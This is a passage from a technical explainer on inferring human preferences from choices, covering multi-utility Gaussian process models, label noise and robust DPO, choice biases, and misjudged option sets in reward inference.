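| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

The prediction of 0.43 for "both" combines two kinds of uncertainty. In the first draw, each cupcake is better on one utility, so Alice would probably keep both. In the other two draws, x is better on both utilities, so she would keep both cupcakes only if she failed to see this. A real learner would use thousands of draws.

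### What fitting costs

ChoiceGP has to store and invert one matrix for each utility, with a row and a column for every different option in the data. The inversion time grows with the cube of the number of options, so doubling the number of different cupcakes makes this step about eight times slower. New plates of the same cupcakes don't enlarge the matrices.

Larger plates make the likelihood slower to compute. The Pareto likelihood compares every pair of options except pairs in which Alice rejected both, so it needs at most 10 comparisons for a plate of five, 45 for a plate of ten and 190 for a plate of twenty. Each comparison evaluates Φ once per utility. With 40,960 plates of ten and five utilities, one pass through the data takes up to about nine million evaluations. This is still far less work than normalising the likelihood over every possible chosen set.

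To handle much larger problems, the learner can use two standard shortcuts, summarising each utility by its values at a few hundred "inducing points" and using a random batch of choices for each adjustment. With 800 inducing points, Benavoli and Azzimonti fitted a pairwise model to 2.68 million preferences derived from 50 people's ratings of 650 films. The model predicted preferences with 90% accuracy, compared with 71% for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a standard recommendation method.

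### How many utilities does Alice have?

The learner has to decide how many utilities to fit. Benavoli and colleagues start with one and add more until the model's predictions of held-out choices stop improving. They measure this with the leave-one-out score, which they calculate by predicting each choice from all the others, taking the logarithm of its predicted probability, and adding up the results. Scores closer to zero are better.

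Refitting the model for every omitted choice would be slow, so they estimate the score from a single fit. They draw utilities from the posterior for all the data, then give more weight to draws that make the omitted choice unlikely, which undoes that choice's influence on the fit. With S draws, the estimated probability of choice z is

$$p(z\mid \text{other choices})\approx\frac{S}{\sum_{s=1}^{S} 1/p(z\mid u^{(s)})}$$

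A single draw that gives a low probability can dominate this formula. If three draws give probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.24, less than half the ordinary average of 0.57. The method therefore smooths the largest weights by fitting a Pareto distribution to them, which is unrelated to the Pareto rule.

They first tested the method on simulated choices from two known utilities:

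| Utilities in the model | 50 plates of three | 50 plates of five | 150 plates of three | 150 plates of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −882 | −1,906 | −3,213 | −6,108 |
| 2 | −34 | −118 | −69 | −84 |
| 3 | −42 | −134 | −80 | −95 |
| 4 | −50 | −152 | −91 | −109 |

The model with two utilities scores best in every column. Its enormous lead over the model with one utility is not very informative, because a model with one utility rules out joint picks. The true score for one utility would therefore be minus infinity, so the finite values presumably come from a numerical safeguard in the software. Distinguishing two utilities from three is a harder test, and those scores differ by 8 to 16.

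The method also found the right number in five data sets where three known quantities determined the choices:

| Data set | 1 utility | 2 utilities | 3 utilities | 4 utilities | 5 utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | −16,335 | −186 | −152 | −160 | −170 |
| EDM | −5,646 | −138 | −136 | −158 | −173 |
| Jura | −11,182 | −254 | −194 | −207 | −223 |
| Slump | −10,754 | −211 | −179 | −199 | −234 |
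| Vehicle | −12,692 | −272 | −174 | −179 | −205 |

These scores come from one of five random splits of the data, and three utilities scored best in all five. For EDM, three utilities beat two by only 2 points.

The method is less reliable with little data. The 2021 paper tested it with an earlier version of the likelihood, on choices that came from two utilities. With 30 choices, it picked two utilities in only four of ten runs, three utilities in another four, and four utilities in the remaining two. It never picked too few utilities, and it was right in six runs with 50 choices and in all ten with 300.

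Fitting too many utilities reduces accuracy less than fitting too few. In the same test with 300 choices, the model predicted 72% of new choices correctly with two utilities, 65% with three and 30% with one. In a later simulation with three true utilities, Benavoli and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same when they fitted four or five.

### ChoiceGP against a neural network

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier had already built a neural network for the same task, and Benavoli and colleagues call this network ChoiceNN. It computes several utilities from an option's features. Training penalises the network when another option dominates, or nearly dominates, one that the person chose, and when no option clearly dominates one that she rejected. The network gives a single estimate of each utility, without error bars.

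Another part of the penalty pushes the network to give similar utilities to similar options, as the kernel does in a Gaussian process. When Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier removed this part and retrained the network, performance dropped significantly.

The network was tested on 14 problems, most of them standard benchmarks for optimisation with several goals. For each problem, 40,960 sets of ten options were generated, and the Pareto rule determined the choices. Performance was measured by the A-mean, the average of the percentage of chosen options and the percentage of rejected options that the network predicts correctly. Random guessing scores 50%. The network averaged over 90% on five of the problems. It had only two utilities, although some problems had five goals.

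Benavoli and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten of these problems and gave both models the correct number of utilities. They report that ChoiceGP significantly outperformed the network, although they present the scores only in a chart. They also found that the network often failed to learn utilities that fitted even its training data.

A smaller example shows how this happens. They generated 500 choices between pairs from a single utility. ChoiceNN recovered it reasonably well when it had one utility to fit. When it had two, it reached different answers from different random starting points, and neither fitted the choices. ChoiceGP with two utilities learned the same curve twice, which is the correct answer. They attribute the difference to how the models store utilities. ChoiceGP can adjust the utility of each training option almost directly, whereas a network has to change weights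 that affect many options.

### Five data sets, and a test on a person

The second comparison used five data sets from engineering and science. In one of them, AM, the options are settings for a 3D printer, and the three utilities are the roughness, strength and stretchiness of the printed part. Benavoli and colleagues gave the models pairs of options from which a simulated person had chosen by the Pareto rule.

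The three rival models, which also use Gaussian processes, can learn only from pairs with a winner, so the researchers named a winner for each joint pick, either by flipping a coin or by taking the option that was better on two of the three measures. The table shows the accuracy of ChoiceGP and of the best rival under each method.

| Data set | ChoiceGP | Best rival, majority winner | Best rival, coin flip |
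|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| EDM | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Jura | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Slump | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

ChoiceGP lost only once, on Slump with majority winners. The coin-flip column probably exaggerates its advantage. If the researchers also used coin flips to name winners in the test data, no model could have predicted those answers. In the majority column, which is a fairer comparison, ChoiceGP leads by three to five percentage points on the other four data sets.

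A computer generated every choice in these tests from known functions. In both comparisons, the choices followed the Pareto rule, which ChoiceGP assumes. The results show that the fitting method can recover utilities when the model is right, but they aren't evidence that people choose this way.

Benavoli and Azzimonti later tried the approach with a student. They showed the student three ellipses at a time from a collection of 50 and asked for those closest to a circle and best aligned with the horizontal and vertical axes. The student could pick several if the two criteria conflicted. The researchers blurred the images to make the task harder. After 160 choices, they fitted the best-on-one model directly to the pixels, training on 90% of the choices and testing on the rest. They repeated this ten times.

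The model correctly predicted whether the student would pick or reject 84% of individual ellipses. If the errors were independent, it would get all three ellipses right on only about 59% of screens. Most errors involved ellipses that were almost equally round and equally well aligned. In one such set, the model predicted that the student would pick two ellipses, but the student picked only one of them.

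This is encouraging for learning from images, but it is a weak test of learning values. The experiment had only one participant, whom the researchers had told what to care about, so it mostly measures whether the model can handle perceptual errors. The label-switching problem also appeared here, because the model found two utilities but the fit does not identify which one is roundness.

### How many options to show at once

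A learner that can choose its questions must decide how many options to show at once. A set of two has three possible answers, so it can provide at most 1.6 bits of information, while a set of five has 31 and can provide almost 5 bits.

However, larger plates also leave it less clear which of the chosen cupcakes beat a rejected one.

This ambiguity affects the leave-one-out scores for the simulated choices. With two utilities and 50 plates, the model gave the omitted choice a typical probability of 0.51 for plates of three but only 0.09 for plates of five. With 150 plates, the probabilities were 0.63 and 0.57, so the gap had nearly disappeared, even though a plate of five has over four times as many possible answers.

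If Alice names only her favourite, larger plates help much less. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, studied a learner that wants to rank n options and can choose which k of them to show in each round. The person picks one winner by the softmax rule. The learner's ranking must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ, except that it may swap options whose softmax weights differ by less than ε. They proved that the number of rounds has to grow in proportion to

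$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{n}{\delta}$$

The set size k does not appear in this formula. Larger sets can reduce the number of rounds by at most a constant factor, because each option wins less often in a larger set, so the learner has to show the set more times.

One of their algorithms illustrates how the two effects cancel. It finds a strong reference option, divides the others into groups of k − 1 and adds the reference option to each group to make sets of k. It then shows each set a number of times proportional to k. For 101 options, using pairs takes 100 sets at 2 units of showings each, or 200 units. Using sets of 11 takes 10 sets at 11 units each, or 110 units. Even showing all 101 options together takes 101 units, about half as many as pairs. Since people need more time to look through 11 options than two, pairs could easily be quicker overall.

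Saha and Gopalan proved that the number of rounds falls by a factor of m if the person ranks her top m options from each set. Their theorems don't cover a person who, like Alice, picks several options without ranking them.

### Choosing the next question

A learner that only wants to find the best options doesn't need to know Alice's utilities for bad cupcakes. Bayesian optimisation uses the current posterior to decide what to try next, and *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation* adapts it to choices with several hidden utilities. Each round has four steps:

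1. Fit the model to all the choices so far and estimate which of the options already tried are undominated.
2. For each possible new option, estimate the probability that the person would pick it alone from a set containing it and all of those undominated options.
3. Select the new option for which the upper end of this estimate, the 95% credible bound, is highest.
4. Show the person the new option with the four old ones it is most likely to dominate, and record her choice.

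Using the upper bound encourages the learner to explore. Suppose the learner puts one new recipe's chance of beating all the current ones at exactly 40%, and another's at anywhere from 5% to 70%. It tries the second recipe, because its chance could be much higher. The researchers set the limit of five options because they assume that people can't efficiently compare more.

The researchers tested the method on six optimisation problems with simulated choices. One problem was to choose the thickness of five reinforced parts in the front of a car. The method started with 20 random options and seven choices from sets of five, then ran for 80 rounds. The researchers compared it with ParEGO, an established method that was given the actual value of every utility. The choice-based method came close to ParEGO's performance on four of the problems, including the car, but took more rounds.

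The rule for selecting a new option is demanding because the option has to dominate all the current best ones. If Alice already has one very tasty cupcake and one very soft one, a recipe that compromises well between them is valuable but dominates neither. The researchers mention the less demanding goal of finding an option that would make her reject at least one of the current ones, but they chose the stricter rule because it is quick to calculate. Even so, the average time to fit the model and select the next option rose from 30 seconds at the start to three minutes by the end, a long wait between questions.

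## Errors that random noise does not describe

A random utility model predicts that people asked the same question twice will contradict themselves half the time when two options are equally good, and almost never when one is far better. Researchers can check this by repeating questions.

### How often people reverse themselves

In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) asked 308 people to choose between money lotteries. Each person answered the same 15 questions five times, without learning how any lottery had turned out. Participants could also answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost them half a pound or half a euro if the computer later drew that question for payment.

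Nine of the questions were choices between two lotteries. The table shows how often people picked one lottery in the first round and the other in the fifth, calculated from the counts for each pair.

| Type of pair | Switched |
|---|---|
| One lottery better by any standard | 3% |
| Same average payout, one clearly safer | 23% |
| Same average payout, one safer over most of the range | 13% |
| Same average payout, neither clearly safer | 29% |
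| All nine pairs | 18% |

People switched more where less was at stake, as ordinary noise would predict, but their choices also became more consistent over the rounds. In the first round, 34% of people gave 15 answers that fitted a single ranking without ties, and the average decision took 21 seconds. By the fifth round, the figures were 57.5% and 8 seconds. At the end, the experimenters showed people the pairs they had switched on and asked which lottery they now preferred. People named their later choice 71% of the time and their earlier one 25.5% of the time. With constant noise, these two figures should have been about equal. People may have been discovering what they wanted, or they may just have remembered their latest answer. Either way, a learner can allow for the change by letting the noise scale shrink from round to round.

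People who label AI outputs seem to reverse themselves more often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. In some of the other 32% of pairs, they may have changed their judgment to "about the same" instead of preferring the other answer.

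These figures overstate the error rate of a single answer, because either of the two answers could be wrong. If every answer is wrong with probability e, two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 32% then means that 20% of answers are wrong, and the 18% rate in the lottery experiment means that about 10% are.

Ratings are unstable too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched PRISM, a public set of chatbot conversation ratings, for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

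These errors depend on the task, however. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, and their ratings stayed stable when they saw the same pair again in reverse order. Raters still disagreed with each other, especially about similarity of meaning.

### Lapses of attention

Someone who isn't looking at the screen presses the wrong button just as often when the utility gap is large, which the logistic rule doesn't allow for. The usual remedy is to assume that with some probability λ she picks at random from the n options, and otherwise follows the model:

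$$P(x)=(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{model}}(x)+\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Paul Christiano and colleagues used this mixture in 2017, with λ = 0.1, when they trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's comparisons of short video clips. Suppose the log-odds in favour of the better clip are 10 and the person picks the other one:

| Likelihood | Probability of the wrong pick | Cost in log-likelihood |
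|---|---|---|
| Logistic rule | 0.000045 | 10.0 |
| Logistic rule with 10% lapses | 0.050 | 3.0 |

In return, a correct pick can never have a probability above 0.95, so it adds at least 0.05 to the loss, where before it added almost nothing.

The mixture also changes the fitted utilities. If Alice picks the better of two cupcakes 94 times out of 100, the best fit under the logistic rule is a utility gap of 2.75. With 10% lapses, about five of her six wrong picks were probably due to inattention, and the best fit is 4.49. If she picks the better cupcake more than 95 times, no finite gap fits best, because even an infinite gap would give only 95 correct picks on average. The prior then has to keep the estimate finite.

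A learner that models lapses can also discount a surprising pick too heavily. In the example with log-odds of 10, it assigns a 99.9% probability to the wrong pick being a lapse. If Alice's taste has changed, a learner that compares the old taste with the new one will still switch to the new one after a few more such picks. A learner that only adjusts its utilities in small steps may not, because each contrary pick changes the estimate about a thousandth as much as it would under the logistic rule.

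When Alice may pick several cupcakes, the random pick has to cover every possible chosen set. A plate of three has seven such sets, so a 10% lapse rate gives each a probability of at least 0.014. The model's probabilities must add up to 1 before the learner mixes them with the random pick, so the best-on-one likelihood would need normalising. A distracted person also probably doesn't pick evenly among the seven sets. She might take the nearest cupcake, or all of them.

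### Labels that flip

A label can also go wrong after the person has decided, for instance if the software records the wrong button. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips with a fixed probability ε. If g is the gap in log-odds and s(g) is the logistic function, the recorded label favours the first option with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,s(g)+\varepsilon\,s(-g)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,s(g)$$

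For pairs, a 5% flip rate gives the same choice probabilities as a 10% lapse rate, because half of all random picks land on the right option anyway. Choices between two options therefore can't distinguish flips from lapses.

Chowdhury and colleagues work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. Its loss L for each pair is minus the log-likelihood of the label. They don't put the flip probability into the likelihood. They correct the loss, using the recorded winner w and loser l:

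$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)-\varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The second term subtracts what flipped labels add on average. Here is the calculation for a gap of 2 and a 10% flip rate:

| Label | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (90% of the time) | 0.127 | −0.123 |
| Flipped (10%) | 2.127 | 2.377 |
| Average | 0.327 | 0.127 |

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that clean labels would have given. The proven upper limit on the trained model's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. This factor is 1.7 at a 20% flip rate and 5 at 40%. Because the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, training with 40% of labels flipped takes 25 times as much data to reach the same limit as with clean labels. In tests with artificially flipped labels, on film reviews and on a set of helpful and harmless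 chatbot answers, the corrected version did better than ordinary DPO.

The lapse mixture and the corrected loss are both meant to be robust, but they treat an outlier in opposite ways. At a gap of 10 with 5% flips, a wrong label adds 3.0 to the loss under the mixture and 10.6 under the corrected loss. Under the corrected loss, each correct label adds −0.56, so 19 correct labels cancel one flip. This works if the model sees many labels for similar pairs. If a pair has only one label, a flexible model can lower its loss without limit by widening the gap in favour of that label, whether or not the label is right.

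A fixed flip rate is also a crude assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches the correction with a fixed rate and suggests 5% to 20%. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate rate for each pair of answers from their length, how predictable their wording is, and the gap between the model's scores for them. They alternate between training this estimate and training the language model. A pair with a flip rate of 0.5 has no influence on training, and above 0.5 the model learns the opposite of the label.

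This could make data from careless labellers usable, but it is partly circular because the model's own scores help determine which labels it treats as correct. A label that reflects an unusual but sincere preference looks just like a flipped one.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses another variant, in which labels flip more often when an example is close to the boundary between the two answers. The logistic rule already includes more errors near the boundary, so these flips need less correcting than flips that are equally likely at any distance from it.

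People often fail to catch wrong labels on their own choices, even when they look at them again. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected answer for its accuracy. This doesn't show that their original picks were random.

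Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores changed the preferred answer in 40% of cases, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps changed it in 23%. However, Wu reversed all the close pairs. A person who can't decide would get about half of them right, so such errors would do less harm.

### Pairs that are hard to compare

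Some choices seem hard even when one option is clearly better, as with two health insurance plans that differ in a dozen ways. A model can allow for this by giving each pair its own noise scale:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{\sigma(x,y)}\right)$$

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalyses a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. If one fixed utility for each snack and one noise scale explained every choice, people should choose KitKat over fruit snacks more than 84% of the time, and the logistic rule predicts 88%. The actual figure was 61%. To fit it, the noise for that pair would have to be about 4.4 times as large as for the others.

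One explanation is that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. But the percentages come from many people, and Si shows that four groups who never make an error would produce them too:

| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Differences between people can't explain every pattern of choices. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. If each person has a fixed ranking, at most 10% put B above A and at most 10% put C above B, so at least 80% must put A above C, which is more than the 60% observed. Si turns this reasoning into a statistical test that also lets individuals make random errors. In both the snack data and a set of judgments about which images look alike, differences between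 people explained the results better than difficulty did.

That is a warning about pooled data, and it doesn't show that individuals find all pairs equally easy to compare. The lottery experiment followed individuals, and they switched most on pairs where neither lottery was clearly safer. But those lotteries also had equal average payouts, so their utilities may have been close. Distinguishing difficult comparisons from close utilities takes many repeated answers from the same person. Even then, a learner that gives every pair its own noise scale can fit any choice percentage above 50 with any positive utility gap, so it needs some rule for how difficulty varies between pairs.

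### Biases that push one way

All the errors so far pull choices towards 50–50, whereas a bias pulls them towards one particular option. In an experiment that Wu recounts, Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. If each position had held a different brand, a softmax learner would have inferred a utility gap of about 1.4 between identical products.

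When a learner treats a systematic error as random noise, more data can make it more confident in the wrong preference. Suppose Alice prefers lemon cupcakes to vanilla by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, but the baker always puts the vanilla one nearer to her, which adds 1 to its score. She then picks vanilla 62% of the time. The learner does not account for the placement and compares two hypotheses, that lemon is better by 0.5 and that vanilla is better by 0.5. The vanilla hypothesis matches her choices, so the evidence for it tends to grow as she makes more of them.

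| Choices | Vanilla picks | Odds that vanilla is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 50 | 31 | 400 to 1 |
| 100 | 62 | 160,000 to 1 |

Doubling the noise scale only slows the growth of the odds for the wrong hypothesis, which still reach 400 to 1 after 100 choices. Allowing for 10% lapses instead gives 47,000 to 1. Any noise that is symmetric between the two cupcakes leaves the choices favoring the same hypothesis. The learner's predictions don't reveal the error either, because the wrong hypothesis correctly predicts that Alice will pick vanilla 62% of the time.

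Adding a term for the bias helps if the data can separate the bias from taste. If the baker swaps the places half the time, Alice picks lemon 82% of the time when it is near and 38% when it is far. These are log-odds of 1.5 and −0.5. Their average, 0.5, is her real preference, and half their difference, 1, is the effect of position. Length is harder to separate from taste in a chatbot's answers, because changing an answer's length also changes the answer in other ways. If labellers favour long answers, their choices alone won't show whether length misleads them or is something they want.

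Ghafouri and colleagues found a bias of this kind in PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores that were on average 13 points higher, out of 100, than those of the less consistent half. With symmetric noise, the two averages should have been about the same. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

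Part of this could be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The data also don't show which half is right. Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether a model with separate parameters for each rater could account for the difference. It could, but the modeller would still have to decide whether a lenient rater is making an error or holds a different opinion.

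### Forcing a choice between incomparable options

People's choices can also look erratic because of how the question is asked. In their 2025 paper on AI safety, Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with two utilities who never misjudges either. She is willing to call two options incomparable, but she has to choose one on the form.

They assume that she settles the matter by weighing up the two utilities, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. Nothing fixes the weight exactly, so it varies a little each time around a typical value t. If g₁ and g₂ are the gaps between options x and y on the two utilities, the weighted gap is

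$$w\,g_1+(1-w)\,g_2=g_2+w\,(g_1-g_2)$$

Its average is t g₁ + (1 − t) g₂. Since only w varies, its standard deviation is τ|g₁ − g₂|, where τ is the standard deviation of the weight. If the weight varies only a little, its distribution is close to normal, and she picks x with probability

$$P(x\text{ over }y)\approx\Phi\left(\frac{t\,g_1+(1-t)\,g_2}{\tau\,|g_1-g_2|}\right)$$

This is the probit likelihood with a noise scale that grows with the conflict between the utilities. For the cupcakes with taste and softness, with t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, it gives:

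| Pair | Gaps | Apparent noise | Picks the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced against plain | (1, 1) | 0 | 100% |
| Balanced against rich | (−1, 2) | 0.3 | 95% |
| Rich against airy | (3, −3) | 0.6 | 50% |

Alice always chooses consistently when one cupcake dominates the other, but she chooses almost at random between a rich one and an airy one. A learner that models her with a single utility function would attribute this to difficulty telling the two apart, even though she can see exactly how they differ.

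That learner can still do fairly well as long as Alice's typical weight stays the same. It finds her average utilities, which correctly put the balanced cupcake first. But it will treat the rich and airy cupcakes as interchangeable, and it will be wrong about small improvements. If both utilities of the rich cupcake rise by 0.1, Alice always prefers the new version to the old one but picks it over the airy one only 57% of the time. The average utility gap is 0.1 in both comparisons, so no single noise scale fits both.

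Averaging the two utilities does the most harm when her priorities change. If she buys a cupcake for a grandfather who needs soft food, and her weight on taste falls to 0.2, the airy cupcake becomes the best choice. A learner that kept both utilities could compute this from the new weight, but one that had averaged them would still recommend the balanced cupcake.

The argument is a proof about one assumed mechanism. Benavoli and colleagues don't test it on people or in simulations, and the 1,000 simulated runs elsewhere in their paper use a person with a single utility. The experimental evidence is mixed. Dohmen and Gerasimou cite three earlier studies in which people who could decline to choose were more consistent than people who had to choose. That fits the argument, but it would also happen if people declined only when the best options were nearly tied.

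Their own experiment had no forced group. In each round, 15% to 16% of people declined at least once, even as their other answers became more consistent. If they had declined only because the lotteries were unfamiliar, that share should have fallen.

But most of the declining seems to have had little to do with conflicting values. People declined 59 times on one hard pair and 192 times on another, which was the same pair with every chance of winning cut in half. The trade-off was the same, but the stakes were smaller and the numbers more awkward, such as a 17.5% chance of a prize. When people looked again at the pairs they had switched on, they answered "I don't know" only 3.5% of the time, perhaps because they had already declined the choices they found impossible. Incomparability therefore seems to have caused few of the remaining reversals.

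There are also practical reasons to make people choose. The kidney study showed that many people who flip a coin have a leaning, which they reveal if they must name a patient. An option to decline also lets people avoid the effort of choosing. In the first round of the lottery experiment, declining and choosing took about equally long, but by the last round people took 5.6 seconds to decline and 8.2 seconds to choose. A chatbot has to give some answer, so its developers need to know which of two answers is better even when the difference is slight.

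A compromise is to ask for a winner and then how strong the preference is, with "can't compare" as a separate answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* recorded strength but trained and tested its model only on the strong preferences, which were 291 of the 821 judgments. By the same calculation as before, its retest figures suggest that about 15% of the "much better" answers and 29% of the "slightly better" ones were wrong. A slight preference would then carry about a third as much information as a strong one, so a learner could keep the slight preferences and give them a larger noise scale.

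## When the option set is misjudged or changes the choice

Every likelihood so far assumes that the learner knows which options the person had, and that the options she rejects do not affect how she compares the others. Either assumption can fail even if she never makes a mistake.

### Option sets that nobody wrote down

A baker who hands Alice a plate knows her options, but a household robot that watches her carry a mug across the room has to guess which other routes she could have taken. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat this and many other kinds of behaviour as choices from an implied option set. Their model also needs a "grounding", which translates each option into something the robot could do, so that the robot can compare the options' utilities and apply the softmax rule.

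| What the person does | Implied option set | What her pick stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Every route she could have shown | That route |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned route, bent to follow the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | The route so far, then standing still |
| Does nothing | The same two options | The whole planned route |
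| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any route that fits the words |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state she could have left it in | Any past behaviour that leads to that state |

If Alice says "Do not go into the water", a robot that stands still has obeyed her. But she could have told it to stay put and didn't, so it can infer that she wants it to go somewhere. An untrodden carpet next to a worn path is evidence that people have avoided walking on the carpet.

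Implied sets can be very informative, because a person who demonstrates one route is choosing it over every other possible route. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the best kind of feedback to ask for at first, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. But the robot never observes an implied set and has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make its inferences worse.

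A robot can easily misjudge the option set when it interprets silence. Suppose it starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that Alice values its plan 1 more than standing still or 1 less. Under the softmax rule, she leaves the robot running with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, so one silent moment multiplies the odds in favour of the plan by 2.7. If the robot counts ten silent moments as separate choices, the odds reach 22,000 to 1. But if Alice was in another room, she made no choice, and the odds should still be even.

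### Assuming the wrong set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both bags will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

If a person picks something outside the assumed set, the robot can tell that its assumption was wrong. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied picks that belong to both the real set and the assumed one. They simulated a robot crossing four 20-by-20 grids. The robot knew that reaching the goal was worth 2 points, but had to learn how a simulated person weighed lava and travel time. She demonstrated the best route among her options, and the robot learned from it twice, once with her real option set and once with a wrong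 one. "Regret" is the number of points the robot lost by using the wrong set.

The researchers sorted the errors by how the two sets overlap and by whether the person really had the best option. They tested 24 pairs of sets for each type of error.

| Assumed set | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many options | Yes | −0.04 |
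| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many options | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so using the wrong set often did no harm. The average of 2.06 comes from a few cases with large regret, the worst of which was 24.7 points.

A theorem explains why the first three averages are so close to zero. If the person would pick the same option from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret, so a loss of 3 points becomes a gain of 3. The average is therefore zero if each error is as likely as its reverse. This condition may well fail in practice, since a designer who overlooks what people can do will tend to err in the same direction.

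The worst type of error can make the robot learn the opposite of the truth. For example, suppose Alice's utility falls by 1 for every extra 0.1 of butter. Her plate holds cupcakes with 0.8 and 0.9 butter, and she takes the one with 0.8. The robot compares the truth with the hypothesis that her utility rises by 1 for every extra 0.1 of butter.

| Assumed plate | Probability of her pick if she dislikes butter | If she likes butter | Odds |
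|---|---|---|---|
| {0.8, 0.9}, the real one | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 to 1 that she dislikes it |
| {0.7, 0.8, 0.9} | 0.24 | 0.24 | Even |
| {0.7, 0.8} | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 that she likes it |

With the last plate, the learner believes that Alice took the most buttery cupcake available. After ten such plates, it would put the odds that she likes butter at 22,000 to 1. The middle plate misleads the learner less because it still includes the 0.9 cupcake, which she did reject.

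Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set when in doubt, since a set that includes all the person's real options also includes the ones she rejected. This is safer, but a large set can still mislead the robot. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a different route would have avoided the lava entirely. The robot's assumed set contained that route as well as everything she had considered, so the robot assumed she had rejected it, and its regret was 0.67. The simulated people never made mistakes, and most of the option sets were random, so the experiments don't show how often each type of error occurs with real people.

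The option set is one part of a model of human choice, and errors in the other parts can also distort the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model can lead to a large error in the inferred utilities. In its experiments, however, the inferred utilities consistently improved as the assumed model came closer to how people behaved.

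### Options the person never noticed

Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options a person actually compares. It can be much smaller than the set in front of her, as with the shopper and her peanuts.

Suppose Alice values vanilla cupcakes 1 unit of utility more than lemon ones. The shop keeps lemon on the counter, where she always sees it, and vanilla on a back shelf, where she notices it on one visit in five. When she sees both, she takes vanilla with probability 0.73, so over all her visits she takes it with probability 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.146. A softmax learner that assumes she always sees both will infer a utility gap of ln(0.146/0.854), or about −1.8, which means she clearly prefers lemon. More visits will increase the learner's confidence in this wrong estimate.

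Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, describe a standard way to include attention, which they credit to Manzini and Mariotti. Alice notices each option x independently with probability γ(x), so the probability that she considers exactly the options in T is

$$P(T \mid A)=\frac{\prod_{x\in T}\gamma(x)\prod_{x\in A\setminus T}\big(1-\gamma(x)\big)}{1-\prod_{x\in A}\big(1-\gamma(x)\big)}$$

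The denominator removes the case in which she notices nothing. She then chooses from T.

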